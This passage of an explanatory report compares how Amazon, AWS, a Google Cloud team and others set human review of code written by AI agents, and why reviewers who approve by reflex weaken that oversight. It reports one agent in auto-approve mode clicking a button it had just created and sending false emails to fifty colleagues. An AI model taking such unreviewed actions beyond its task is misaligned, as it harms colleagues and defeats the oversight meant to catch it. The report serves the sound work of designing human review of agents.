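An organisation can then relax its approvals in stages. It records what the agent recommended, what the person decided and what happened afterwards. If the person and the agent keep agreeing on a kind of operation and the results are good, the organisation can replace prior approval with a later check, and eventually drop the check. It should restore human approval if the results get worse, and it should keep some limits permanently.

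However, agreement between people and agents is weak evidence that an agent is ready for more freedom if the people have stopped reading. A reviewer who approves everything by reflex will agree with the agent every time. Records of later outcomes correct for this only when faults come to light. An organisation that follows this plan should also slip some known bad recommendations into the queue and see whether reviewers reject them.

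A second AWS document, *Balancing speed and safety*, recommends human approval for most pull requests, with a mandatory deep review and a second reviewer for changes that are security-sensitive or contain new logic. Simple, low-risk changes can get a lighter review, and AWS expects some to qualify for automatic approval as the tools improve. It advises enforcing approval with branch protection and placing one human checkpoint after the security scans and another before the change goes into production. AWS also says the agent that wrote the code shouldn't review it, and suggests using a different model for the reviewer where practical.

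AWS gives this advice to customers and doesn't claim that its own engineers follow it. A company can require two reviewers for its payment system and still believe, without contradiction, that approving hundreds of routine commands wastes attention.

### The October guideline

On 27 October 2026, Amazon published a revised description of what it expects from software engineers in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026). The description stresses results over the choice of tools. *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* (Bishop, 2026) reported on the change a week later.

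The guideline is mainly aimed at "tokenmaxxing", in which employees inflate their use of AI to look productive. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon tells engineers to stop ‘tokenmaxxing’ to look productive* reports that some staff had been giving an internal agent unnecessary work to raise their scores. According to the guideline, counts of tokens, code changes and code reviews are "deeply flawed" measures when managers separate them from actual results. It describes an engineer's discovery that current tools don't help with a task as "a finding, not a failing". Amazon still expects AI to be central to software engineering, as TechRadar's *Amazon warns engineers just using more AI doesn't make them more productive* also reports.

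Neither account mentions a rule on who must approve agents' code, so the guideline doesn't confirm or replace the reported sign-off rule. The guideline could still affect review. Rewarding people for using more AI gives them a reason to open unnecessary pull requests, which colleagues then have to read. Rewarding the number of reviews would encourage quick approvals. Removing both incentives might improve review without adding approvers, but Amazon has given no figures to test that.

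### Google and the AI laboratories

Boonstra (2026), an engineer in Google Cloud's Office of the CTO, describes in *When AI writes the code, who reviews it?* how her team reviews code now that agents write much of it. One feature was so large that no reviewer could understand all of it. The team tried to split it, but the parts depended on one another, and one of them had to wait for a reviewer in another time zone. By the end of the week the main branch was broken.

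Each of the team's pull requests now includes an AI-written summary of what changes, what might break and how risky it is. Reviewers in distant time zones can also give a "Conditional LGTM" ("looks good to me"), an approval that takes effect only if the tests pass. The aim was to eliminate 12-hour delays.

A team on GitHub can get a similar effect with a required status check. If a test fails and the agent pushes a correction, the team's ruleset cancels the approval so that someone reads the new version. This brings back the delay, but only for changes that failed a test.

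Boonstra also says that developers on her team began clicking "Approve" by reflex when agents constantly asked for small permissions. Her first-hand account supports Brandwine's argument, though it is one engineer's impression. The team set quiet hours for approval requests. In a separate incident, an agent in auto-approve mode clicked a button it had just created and sent false emails to fifty colleagues. As with Kiro, the harm happened before there was a pull request to review. The team then tightened its automatic controls, partly with a policy engine that checks permission before the agent uses a tool.

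These are one team's habits, not a rule for all of Google. It is hard to find a public rule from Anthropic, OpenAI or Microsoft that states how many of their own people must approve code their agents wrote. Anthropic and Microsoft's GitHub more readily describe what customers can do. Their own engineers may work under stricter or looser rules.

The share of a laboratory's code that agents write doesn't indicate how the laboratory reviews that code. A laboratory where agents write nine-tenths of the code might have two engineers read every change, or it might merge most changes after automated tests alone.

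The statements that Hembree collects from Google, Microsoft and IBM deal with different subjects, and none covers who should approve a pull request. Google Cloud's chief operating officer was talking about defence against cyberattacks, Microsoft's chief executive about AI systems that learn from a company's workflows, and IBM about human accountability throughout AI development. The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention* nevertheless says that all three companies agree with what Brandwine said in his interview.

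### How the cases compare

The table includes the simpler rules of the Ministry of Justice, Open edX and the payment card standard, which apply whether or not an agent wrote the code. It also includes the business software company that He and colleagues studied, which deliberately moved some pull requests to automatic approval. "Not stated" means the answer isn't clear from the accounts described here.

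| Case | What triggers the review | Who approves | How it is enforced | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS after December 2025, confirmed by Amazon | Access to production systems | A peer | Not stated | None |
| Amazon's sign-off rule, reported and denied | AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level engineers | A senior engineer | No software described | None |
| Amazon's 90-day reset, reported | Changes to about 335 critical systems | Two reviewers | Approval tool and automated rules | None |
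| One Google Cloud team | Every pull request | A colleague, sometimes on condition that tests pass | Tests; a merge block is not stated | No figures |
| Ministry of Justice | Every pull request | People, through the existing process | Written guidance; software not stated | None |
| Open edX | All merged code | A responsible person | Written guidance; software not stated | None |
| Card-payment businesses | Manual code review of their own software before release | Someone other than the author, and management | An assessor can ask for evidence | None |
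| The company in He and colleagues' study | Some pull requests go to automatic approval | A person or an AI reviewer | Automatic approval for selected changes | Human review fell from 89% to 68%; reverts fell slightly |

Only Amazon's disputed sign-off rule applies specifically to AI-assisted changes. The others apply to all changes or depend on what a change affects, which software can check more easily than whether AI helped write it. The 90-day reset is the most similar to the shop's arrangement because it adds a second reviewer where a failure would hurt customers most.

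Only the last row has before-and-after figures, and it describes a company that reduced human review while its output grew. The company's revert rate can't show whether more security flaws got through. None of the organisations that reportedly added reviewers has published how many serious faults the additional reviewer stopped, which would be the most useful figure.
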